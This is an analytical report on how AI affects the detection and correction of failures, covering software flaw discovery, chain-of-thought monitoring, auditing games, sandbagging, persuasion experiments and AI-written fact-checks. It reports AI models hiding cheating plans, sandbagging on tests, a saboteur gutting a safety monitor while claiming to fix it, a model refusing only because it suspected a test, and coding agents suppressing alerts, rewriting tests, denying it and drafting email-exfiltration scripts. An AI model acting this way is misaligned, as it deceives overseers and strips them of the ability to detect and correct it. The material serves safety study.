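These cases are unusual. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws in its data. VulnCheck's researcher concludes that frontier AI is helping defenders more than attackers for now.

Developers haven't been fixing software flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an effort to use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers do. By 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports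 were recent, but acknowledged that the volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Companies using one of its tools on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for anyone else.

### Whether more investment helps attackers or defenders

The imbalance may be temporary. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later. In their model of software, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so until one side has found everything, the expected number is

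*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If both search a system with 100 flaws equally hard and each finds 10, the two sets will mostly differ, and the attacker can use about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and when both have found all 100, the attacker can use none.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and give four conditions that together produce it:

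- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, attackers can find gaps.
- An attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because defensive missiles in large enough numbers would interfere with one another. Software could meet it if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides used similar AI tools and so tended to find the same flaws.

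But the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use *A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*). With equal effort, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found *N*/(2*r*). If *r* is less than a half, that peak lies beyond *N*, so the number never starts to fall. For example, if the defender repairs 40% of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use about 10 when each side has found 10, 40 when each has found 50, and 60 when each has found all 100. Better discovery tools on both sides would therefore make things worse for defenders with a backlog like this.

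Many organisations may be in that position. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that such organisations have escaped many attacks because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each attack cheaper, so small targets become worthwhile. They expect many of these targets to invest in defence only after suffering serious damage.

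Investment in defence can also give attackers something new to attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps attackers and defenders. In its model, offensive AI makes attacks more potent and can also erode the defence, but only if the defenders use AI themselves.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, because people mean so many things by the term and should push the balance toward defence whatever the answer. The balance also leaves out whether victims can recover, which is important for correction. A company that suffers ten break-ins a year and recovers from all of them is better placed than one that suffers a single break-in and loses its backups.

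### From attackers to accidents

In an accident, unlike an attack, no one is looking for flaws to exploit. Suppose that 10 of a system's 100 flaws would each eventually cause an accident, and that the owner finds and fixes flaws at random. Fixing half of the flaws prevents about five accidents, and each further repair helps by the same amount on average. Early investment doesn't make things worse, because no attacker is investing in response. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore seems too pessimistic about the short run for ordinary bugs like the one at Knight Capital.

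Optimism about defenders' long-run prospects may be excessive, because they can finish finding and fixing flaws only if the number of flaws stays roughly constant. A company that deploys AI keeps adding software, permissions and connections between systems. Knight Capital's accident happened when new code interacted with an old function, and a search of either one alone might have missed the problem.

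Harm caused by AI agents falls between accident and attack. Nobody at AISI or PocketOS wanted the agent to do harm, but each agent kept looking for ways around an obstacle, and the better an agent is at this, the more gaps it will find. *A* in the formula therefore rises when the defender buys a more capable agent, even if there is no attacker. The early phase that favours attack could then recur with accidents. But unlike a victim of crime, the owner can lower *A* directly by giving the agent fewer permissions, which is much easier than finding every flaw.

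### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

AI already speeds up finding flaws, reading logs and drafting repairs, but it helps much less with the steps that follow. Someone has to test a patch and install it on every affected machine, and a hospital may have to wait until it can safely take a system offline. Physical work also remains slow. Kutscher describes malicious software on routers and similar devices that routinely survives a reboot and standard clean-up, so engineers may have to rebuild or replace the equipment. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure instead of cleaning it, according to SANS.

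Legal authority is slower still. The SEC announced its charges against Knight more than 14 months after a failure that lasted 45 minutes.

People can do much of this slow work before a failure by agreeing on who may stop a system, installing automatic limits, and keeping spare equipment. Kutscher recommends storing backups in a form that nobody can alter, separating them from the company's main login system, and keeping logs for much longer than 90 days. Such measures lower the disabling rate even if nobody reacts faster.

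An automatic stop works only if the failing system can't switch it off, so limits don't constrain an agent that can change them. A stop can also cause a failure of its own, as the automatic withdrawal of Facebook's DNS servers did.

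## Whether failures of opaque systems can be found and explained

Investigators could trace Knight Capital's losses to a particular function in its code, but they can't trace a language model's failures this way because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and even its developers can't read those numbers to learn what it will do or why.

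People therefore look for faults in other ways. They can study the model's internal activity, but most of it is still unreadable. They can read its chain of thought, but this may omit or misstate the real reasons for its behavior. They can also test how it behaves, but a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The obstacles hinder different parts of correction. When nobody can read a system's workings, the main difficulty is attribution. A hospital may notice that its software recommends the wrong doses and never learn why. Misleading reasoning can also weaken detection, because a monitor that sees an innocent explanation has nothing to report. If a system behaves well only under test, testing will miss its faults before release, when they are usually easiest to fix.

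### Reading what a model writes

The chain of thought is convenient evidence because it is in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read the reasoning of others and flag signs of cheating on coding tasks. The reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat, such as "Let's hack". A person looking for the same cheating in the finished work might have to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code.

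When OpenAI penalised models for thinking about cheating, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intentions. A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the plan to cheat or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. A developer who did so anyway might see fewer warnings and conclude that the model had improved, when the training had made its misbehaviour harder to detect.

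Without such pressure the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises an April 2025 finding that reasoning models don't always report their reasoning accurately. A more encouraging summary, from October 2025, reports that models of the time couldn't reason about malicious tasks undetected if a monitor read both their reasoning and their outputs. But in May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitors.

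A written plan to cheat is much stronger evidence of a fault than a clean transcript is of its absence. OpenAI now offers developers a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor also runs separately from the agent, so the agent may already have acted by the time the monitor stops it.

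### How auditing games work

Researchers can measure how well people find hidden faults by planting the faults themselves. They call such an experiment an auditing game, and it usually goes as follows:

1. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, such as a secret loyalty to one country. It may also train the model to deny the flaw.
2. The red team may add some harmless models, so that auditors can't win by suspecting everything.
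3. A blue team receives the models, a set of permitted tools and often a time limit, but not the answer.
4. The blue team names the flaw or picks out the flawed models, and the organisers compare its answer with what the red team did.

The known answer is the main attraction. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether they missed something.

Anthropic built a model with a hidden goal, first as a challenge for human research teams. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), it set AI agents the same challenge. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) created 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in four different ways. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, looked for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt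 saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model trained to sabotage the company.

| Game | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden goal | One AI agent | Chat, training data, internal activity | Found the goal in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | Many AI agents that pooled their findings | The same | Found it in 42% of attempts |
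| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | One AI agent | Chat | About 37% success |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | One AI agent | Chat, plus a second model that generates varied prompts | Over 50% success with the best tools |
| Taylor and colleagues, sandbagging | Three or four people | Chat, transcripts, internal activity | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, sandbagging | The same people | Also allowed to train the models | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
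| Treutlein and colleagues, open sabotage | One AI agent | About 2,100 automated test conversations | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, open sabotage | The agent and one person | The same conversations | Classified all 5 models correctly |

The results are not directly comparable. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent submit up to ten guesses and counted a success if any was right. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide, whereas Taylor's red team tried its best to fool the auditors.

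### What the successful auditors had

In Anthropic's hidden-goal game, the agents needed tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data. A developer has both, but an outside auditor usually needs the developer's permission to get either. Single agents tended to fixate on their first theory, which is why pooling the findings of many helped so much. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the 42% figure may be somewhat too high.

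Access to internal activity mattered less for Sheshadri and colleagues, whose best tools generated many different prompts and collected the responses. One of their models, for example, gave enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who didn't mention Anthropic would see nothing odd. But when the agent had the model write messages as a user might, it produced lines like "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety", because its training data included such users. The agent sent these lines back to the model and noticed the sudden praise.

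Tools for studying internal activity helped mainly with the easier models, but sometimes helped a great deal. One raised the agent's success rate at finding a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. More often, a tool that produced the right evidence didn't help the agent much. Agents would use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, or would see the telltale behaviour and not recognise it as the answer. Better tools don't necessarily improve detection, as OpenAI found when its staff investigated the June alert and let the agents continue.

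Evidence can be lost even after software has found it. Summaries of individual conversations with the Anthropic saboteurs almost always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the three saboteurs the agent's overall report did not. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2. The average is then about 2.08, close to a harmless model's 2. A human auditor avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and identified all five models within two hours.

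In one of those transcripts, Anthropic had asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor. The saboteur reported that the monitor was fixed, but it had emptied the lists of patterns the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, so the monitor would have kept running without finding anything.

### Underperformance and awareness of tests

Sandbagging is a particular problem because developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. AISI's red team created sandbaggers by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Each model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the password, which proved that it was hiding an ability.

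The red team made the sandbaggers imitate a weaker model's answers, so they looked merely less able. It also gave harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

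The auditors did better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a way to remove sandbagging even when developers can't tell whether there is any. Unusually, the problem was easier to fix than to detect. But training on other kinds of tasks didn't work, so a developer would have no demonstration to use for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

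A model that recognises a test could also hide bad behaviour. In one of Anthropic's test conversations, a user pressed a saboteur model to release another model without permission. The saboteur reasoned that the release would serve its goal of harming Anthropic, but that refusing might earn trust if the request was a test, so it refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have rated it well, but its written reasoning revealed the motive.

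Treutlein and colleagues say they have not yet tried saboteurs that hide their aims or recognise tests. This is a large gap, because these are the models auditors most need to catch. Anthropic has been making its automated tests more realistic, which should help, but more capable models will probably detect subtler signs that a conversation is artificial.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these games could make auditing look easier than it is, because planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. A red team usually plants one strong flaw and checks that it shows up, whereas a natural flaw might appear in one conversation in a hundred thousand. Auditors in a game also know that somebody has probably hidden something.

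Games also contain far more flawed models than auditors are likely to meet elsewhere. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly accuses 20% of sound ones. If half of the models are flawed, about 82% of its accusations are right. If only one model in 50 is flawed, about 8% are. Developers who had investigated a dozen false alarms might then stop taking the audit seriously. (These rates are invented, but AISI's auditors accused every harmless model in the first phase of their game.)

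Red teams can make flaws harder to find than naturally occurring ones. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide their flaws, one group of models disclosed them in response to about 51% of prompts asking about them, and another in response to about 9%. The most effective training reduced both figures to 2% or less. A model with a natural flaw may not have had such training, so asking about the flaw might reveal it. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained sandbagging directly into their models, which prevented auditors from finding it in a chain of thought. A model that worked out when to sandbag might write out its reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

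The clearest evidence that an audit's success rate depends partly on how the red team planted the flaw comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted the same behaviours in different ways. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were consistently easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The objection that these rates don't carry over to ordinary models seems right, but the claim that natural flaws must be harder to find seems too strong.

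Auditors find some flaws that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's auditing agents found notable behaviours of this kind in Claude 4 before its release. Nobody knows what share of Claude 4's flaws they found, because no complete list exists.

Some natural flaws appear only once a system is in use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents had weakened monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

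In one case, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent first decided that this didn't cover safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The other agent removed a monitor while copying some code, and replaced a test that required monitoring to be present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it denied it.

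An OpenAI researcher later clarified that the agents had changed monitoring in the code they were editing, not the monitoring of their own behaviour, which he expected to be much harder to switch off, according to Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed both cases on the day they happened. It did so even though one agent gave a false account of what it had done.

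OpenAI was much less successful at identifying the cause. It doesn't know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little about a tendency to look for excuses to evade monitoring. To investigate, OpenAI plans to restart the agents from the same point many times to see how they continue, compare their behaviour in paired tests and examine their internal activity. Meanwhile, it has told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable this kind of monitoring, which doesn't require knowing the cause.

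In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure caused the fault, and developers would have to understand how it did so to avoid repeating the fault in the next model.

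### Automated alignment researchers

The best recent evidence that AI can speed up correction comes from an experiment on faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to repair ten such faults, including deception, a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, and obedience to hidden instructions. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open-weight models.

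For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. After an automated reviewer approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

The score measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each of three to five tests, so moving from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. Agents therefore couldn't win by improving on one test alone. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability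 was disqualified.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results partly answer the worry that training against a test only teaches a model to pass it, as happened when OpenAI penalised bad thoughts. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a combined safety measure, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of MacAskill's ladder, in which one system helps people align the next, although the measure covers only the ten faults.

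Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. They conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in numbers people can't match, for people to refine. This is plausible because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

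Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewer that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

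### Repairing known faults and finding unknown ones

This experiment is mostly about fixing faults. Someone had already noticed each fault, described it and built tests for it, and without those tests the agents would have had nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and suggest training models to forecast new faults. That might help, but they haven't shown that it works.

More capable models may get better at hiding faults. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 was better than Claude 3.5 at deliberately doing poor research when asked to, and that simple monitors didn't catch such sabotage. In July 2026 it published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. These results show what models can do in particular situations, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

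Developers can combine several detection methods, but this helps much less if the methods fail together. If three checks each miss 10% of faults, one fault in a thousand escapes all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten escapes when they all miss the same faults. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about methods for making models safe, and tentatively conclude that many of them could fail under the same conditions. They leave monitoring and safety tests out of their analysis, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from those methods.

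The same question applies to the three ways of looking for faults. A model that can recognise a test might also keep its plans out of its written reasoning, so testing the model and reading its reasoning could fail together. Studying its internal activity has a better chance of working when the other two fail. In AISI's game, probes detected a sandbagging model that was hard to catch through conversation. But they also flagged harmless models, so they aren't yet a substitute for the other methods.

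More capable AI therefore seems likely to raise the correction rate for faults that people can already measure. For faults that a model conceals, it is unclear whether the rate would rise or fall, and the audits so far don't justify much confidence either way. Even known faults may take longer to repair if they appear only during long tasks. In two days, five agents could run at most 480 experiments if each took 30 minutes, but only five if each took the full two days.

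## Whether AI weakens or widens public scrutiny

Even when experts find and explain a failure, other people often have to agree before anyone corrects it. A regulator needs political support to close a popular service, and an engineer who wants to halt a launch has to convince the board. AI could make agreement harder by persuading people that nothing is wrong, or by making them so attached to a system that they defend it. It could also flood them with false evidence, and once fakes are common, people may stop believing true evidence as well. But anyone with a chatbot can now check claims that used to take an expert to check, so AI could also produce many more critics.

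### Persuasion by volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners favour, such as appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

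Larger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Companies with the largest models therefore won't be the only ones with persuasive AI.

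Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the source of the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing. A developer who trained a model only to persuade might therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

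### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

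| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters.

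AI also raised more real money than human canvassers did. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

This kind of persuasion is hard to scrutinise while it is happening. In a conversation of typical length, 14 minutes, 37 claims would mean one every 23 seconds, which is much too fast to look them up. Participants could not rely on instinct either, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

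In a follow-up five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### From a changed opinion to an unnoticed error

None of this shows that AI could stop a society from noticing a mistake. The participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so there was no hidden failure for them to miss. They were also paid to talk to a stranger for several minutes. Outside an experiment, they could have ended the chat or asked a friend, and they would probably have heard from the other side, which might also have used AI.

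How much AI persuasion weakens scrutiny also depends on how many people must resist it. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose ten inspectors each suspect a fault, and an AI has a 48% chance of talking each one out of it, independently of the others. The chance that it would persuade all ten is less than one in a thousand, and a single inspector who held out could keep looking. But if a shutdown required six of the ten votes, the vote would fail more than half the time.

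Persuasion therefore seems a greater threat to authority than to detection. But it is generous to assume that inspectors are independent, since an argument that convinced one would probably convince others. Some posts also have only one inspector, such as a single on-call engineer who decides whether an alert deserves attention, and there one persuasive conversation may be enough to get the alert ignored.

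The fading also helps some institutions more than others. A year-long inquiry could outlast the effect of one conversation, but an election held the next day would come before the effect had faded. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. That possibility is a particular worry where a state controls both the chatbots and the news.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

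The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had each named. The effects were unusually large, at about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. Many researchers had assumed that such beliefs met social or emotional needs and that brief exposure to evidence would therefore not change them.

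Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why the AI had worked, removing one feature at a time. The AI still persuaded participants when they knew it was meant to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Only forbidding it to use facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. The researchers suggest that people might do as well as AI if they had the same evidence at hand. If so, the public is easier to correct than many researchers thought, and the problem was that too few people knew enough about each theory to answer it.

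AI can use apparent facts to promote conspiracy theories just as well as to debunk them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version did about the same. Participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated them as stronger and more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard arguments against it.

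Three other results are more encouraging:

- A second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage and left belief below where it had started.
- Telling the model to use only accurate information cut its effect in favour of a conspiracy to 4.6 points, while its effect against one stayed at about 11.
- Participants were much more willing to write posts against a conspiracy after hearing the case against it, but hearing the case for it did little to make them spread it.

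The first result came under favourable conditions, because participants were corrected immediately and told that the AI had misled them. In ordinary life, a correction may arrive weeks later or not at all. The second result depends on the developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for a conspiracy, while leading models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in at least 88% of conversations. Even a model that makes only true statements can mislead by selecting which facts to mention, and someone who checks each statement separately will find nothing wrong.

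AI can also reduce suspicion when the facts are still unclear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, participants' belief in their own conspiracy theory fell about 7 points further than in a control group. Evidence of any effect on later conspiracy beliefs was mixed.

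Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions. That was probably the right approach in this case. But some conspiracies are real, and people who uncover a failure often suspect it before they can prove it. An AI that was good at talking people out of unproven suspicions would also delay confirmation of the few that were right. These experiments can't show how long that delay would be, because the researchers chose which side the AI took.

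### The return of GPT-4o

People may also resist a correction because they like the product. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's personality and others because they had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

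OpenAI was always technically and legally able to withdraw GPT-4o, but for about six months it was no longer willing to. It had withdrawn the model to make way for a new one, not to repair a dangerous fault, so the case is weak evidence that users' attachment to a model can block a safety measure. The users could even be seen as correcting OpenAI, since they told the company it had misjudged what they needed.

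Still, a company would face the same pressure if it withdrew a model for being harmful. The pressure might be strongest for faults that users enjoy, such as a habit of agreeing with them, because the people most affected would be the least likely to complain. The eventual retirement suggests that attachment is more likely to delay a correction than to prevent it, but a six-month delay would matter a great deal if the model were doing serious damage.

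### False evidence and doubts about true evidence

AI makes it easy to fabricate documents, images and recordings. Fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody, because they make genuine evidence less credible. Suppose that one in 100 recordings of officials taking bribes is fake and that viewers can't tell which. They should be 99% confident that a new recording is genuine. If half of all such recordings are fake, they should be only 50% confident. A guilty official can then dismiss a genuine recording as a fabrication, an advantage sometimes called the liar's dividend. This weakens both detection and attribution, because people can't rely on the evidence they have.

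False evidence can also build up without anyone forging it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *uncertainty laundering* for what happens when a weakly supported answer from an AI system ends up in a polished document that leaves out how weak the support was. Another system may later cite that document as a source. They think accumulating documents of this kind could degrade the information that people need for oversight.

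A related problem is that a correction can exist without reaching the reader, and retracted research makes this measurable. According to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers appear in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers. In 79% of a sample of these cases, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction, so a model's training data from peS2o would include the original claim without any sign that it was withdrawn.

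Scientists also make this mistake without AI. In a separate sample of retracted papers, other researchers had cited 53% a year or more after the retraction. But a public database correctly marked nearly all the papers in that sample as retracted, so an AI system that consulted it could avoid most of these errors. Having AI systems check the database would be much easier than teaching every scientist to do so.

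### Finding errors in published research

AI is already quite good at finding mistakes that human reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 per paper.

The researchers checked 316 of these flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or mislead its readers. They were evaluating their own tool, and they had picked papers in which it had already flagged something potentially serious, so the false-alarm rate may differ in other papers.

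*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics and computer science papers with known errors in their equations or proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in 26 such papers. That is impressive for a single automated reading, but the figure doesn't show how many sound passages the model would question.

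People still have to check every flag, including the false alarms. At 4.7 flags per paper, the 2,500 papers have nearly 12,000. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the job would take about 1,950 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and a sixth of that time would be spent on false alarms. Searching all the papers by hand would take far longer.

People could also use such a tool to discredit inconvenient findings. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so a critic could almost always produce a list of alleged errors, most of them real but few of them important. Wider scrutiny therefore helps correction only if readers can distinguish minor errors, such as a wrong cross-reference, from serious ones, such as a broken proof.

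### Fact-checks that AI writes

AI now writes much of the public fact-checking on the social network X. Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose Community Notes on misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%.

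Readers seem to like AI-written fact-checks. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, particularly on the right.

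The share of notes shown publicly is a less reliable measure. In Li and Bakker's data, 13% of AI notes and 18% of human notes were shown, but AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports a higher rate for AI notes, 14.1% compared with 9.0% for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, which is probably the fairest comparison, AI notes scored slightly better than human notes.

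However, raters can find a note helpful even when it is false. People in the persuasion experiments were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims, and raters may be too. Notes are easier to check in some ways, though, since they are short, usually link to a source and stay on the screen while raters check them. Li and Bakker's AI writer also helped least on posts about AI-generated content, where it had little or no advantage, and AI makes such fakes more common.

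### Many checkers and few models

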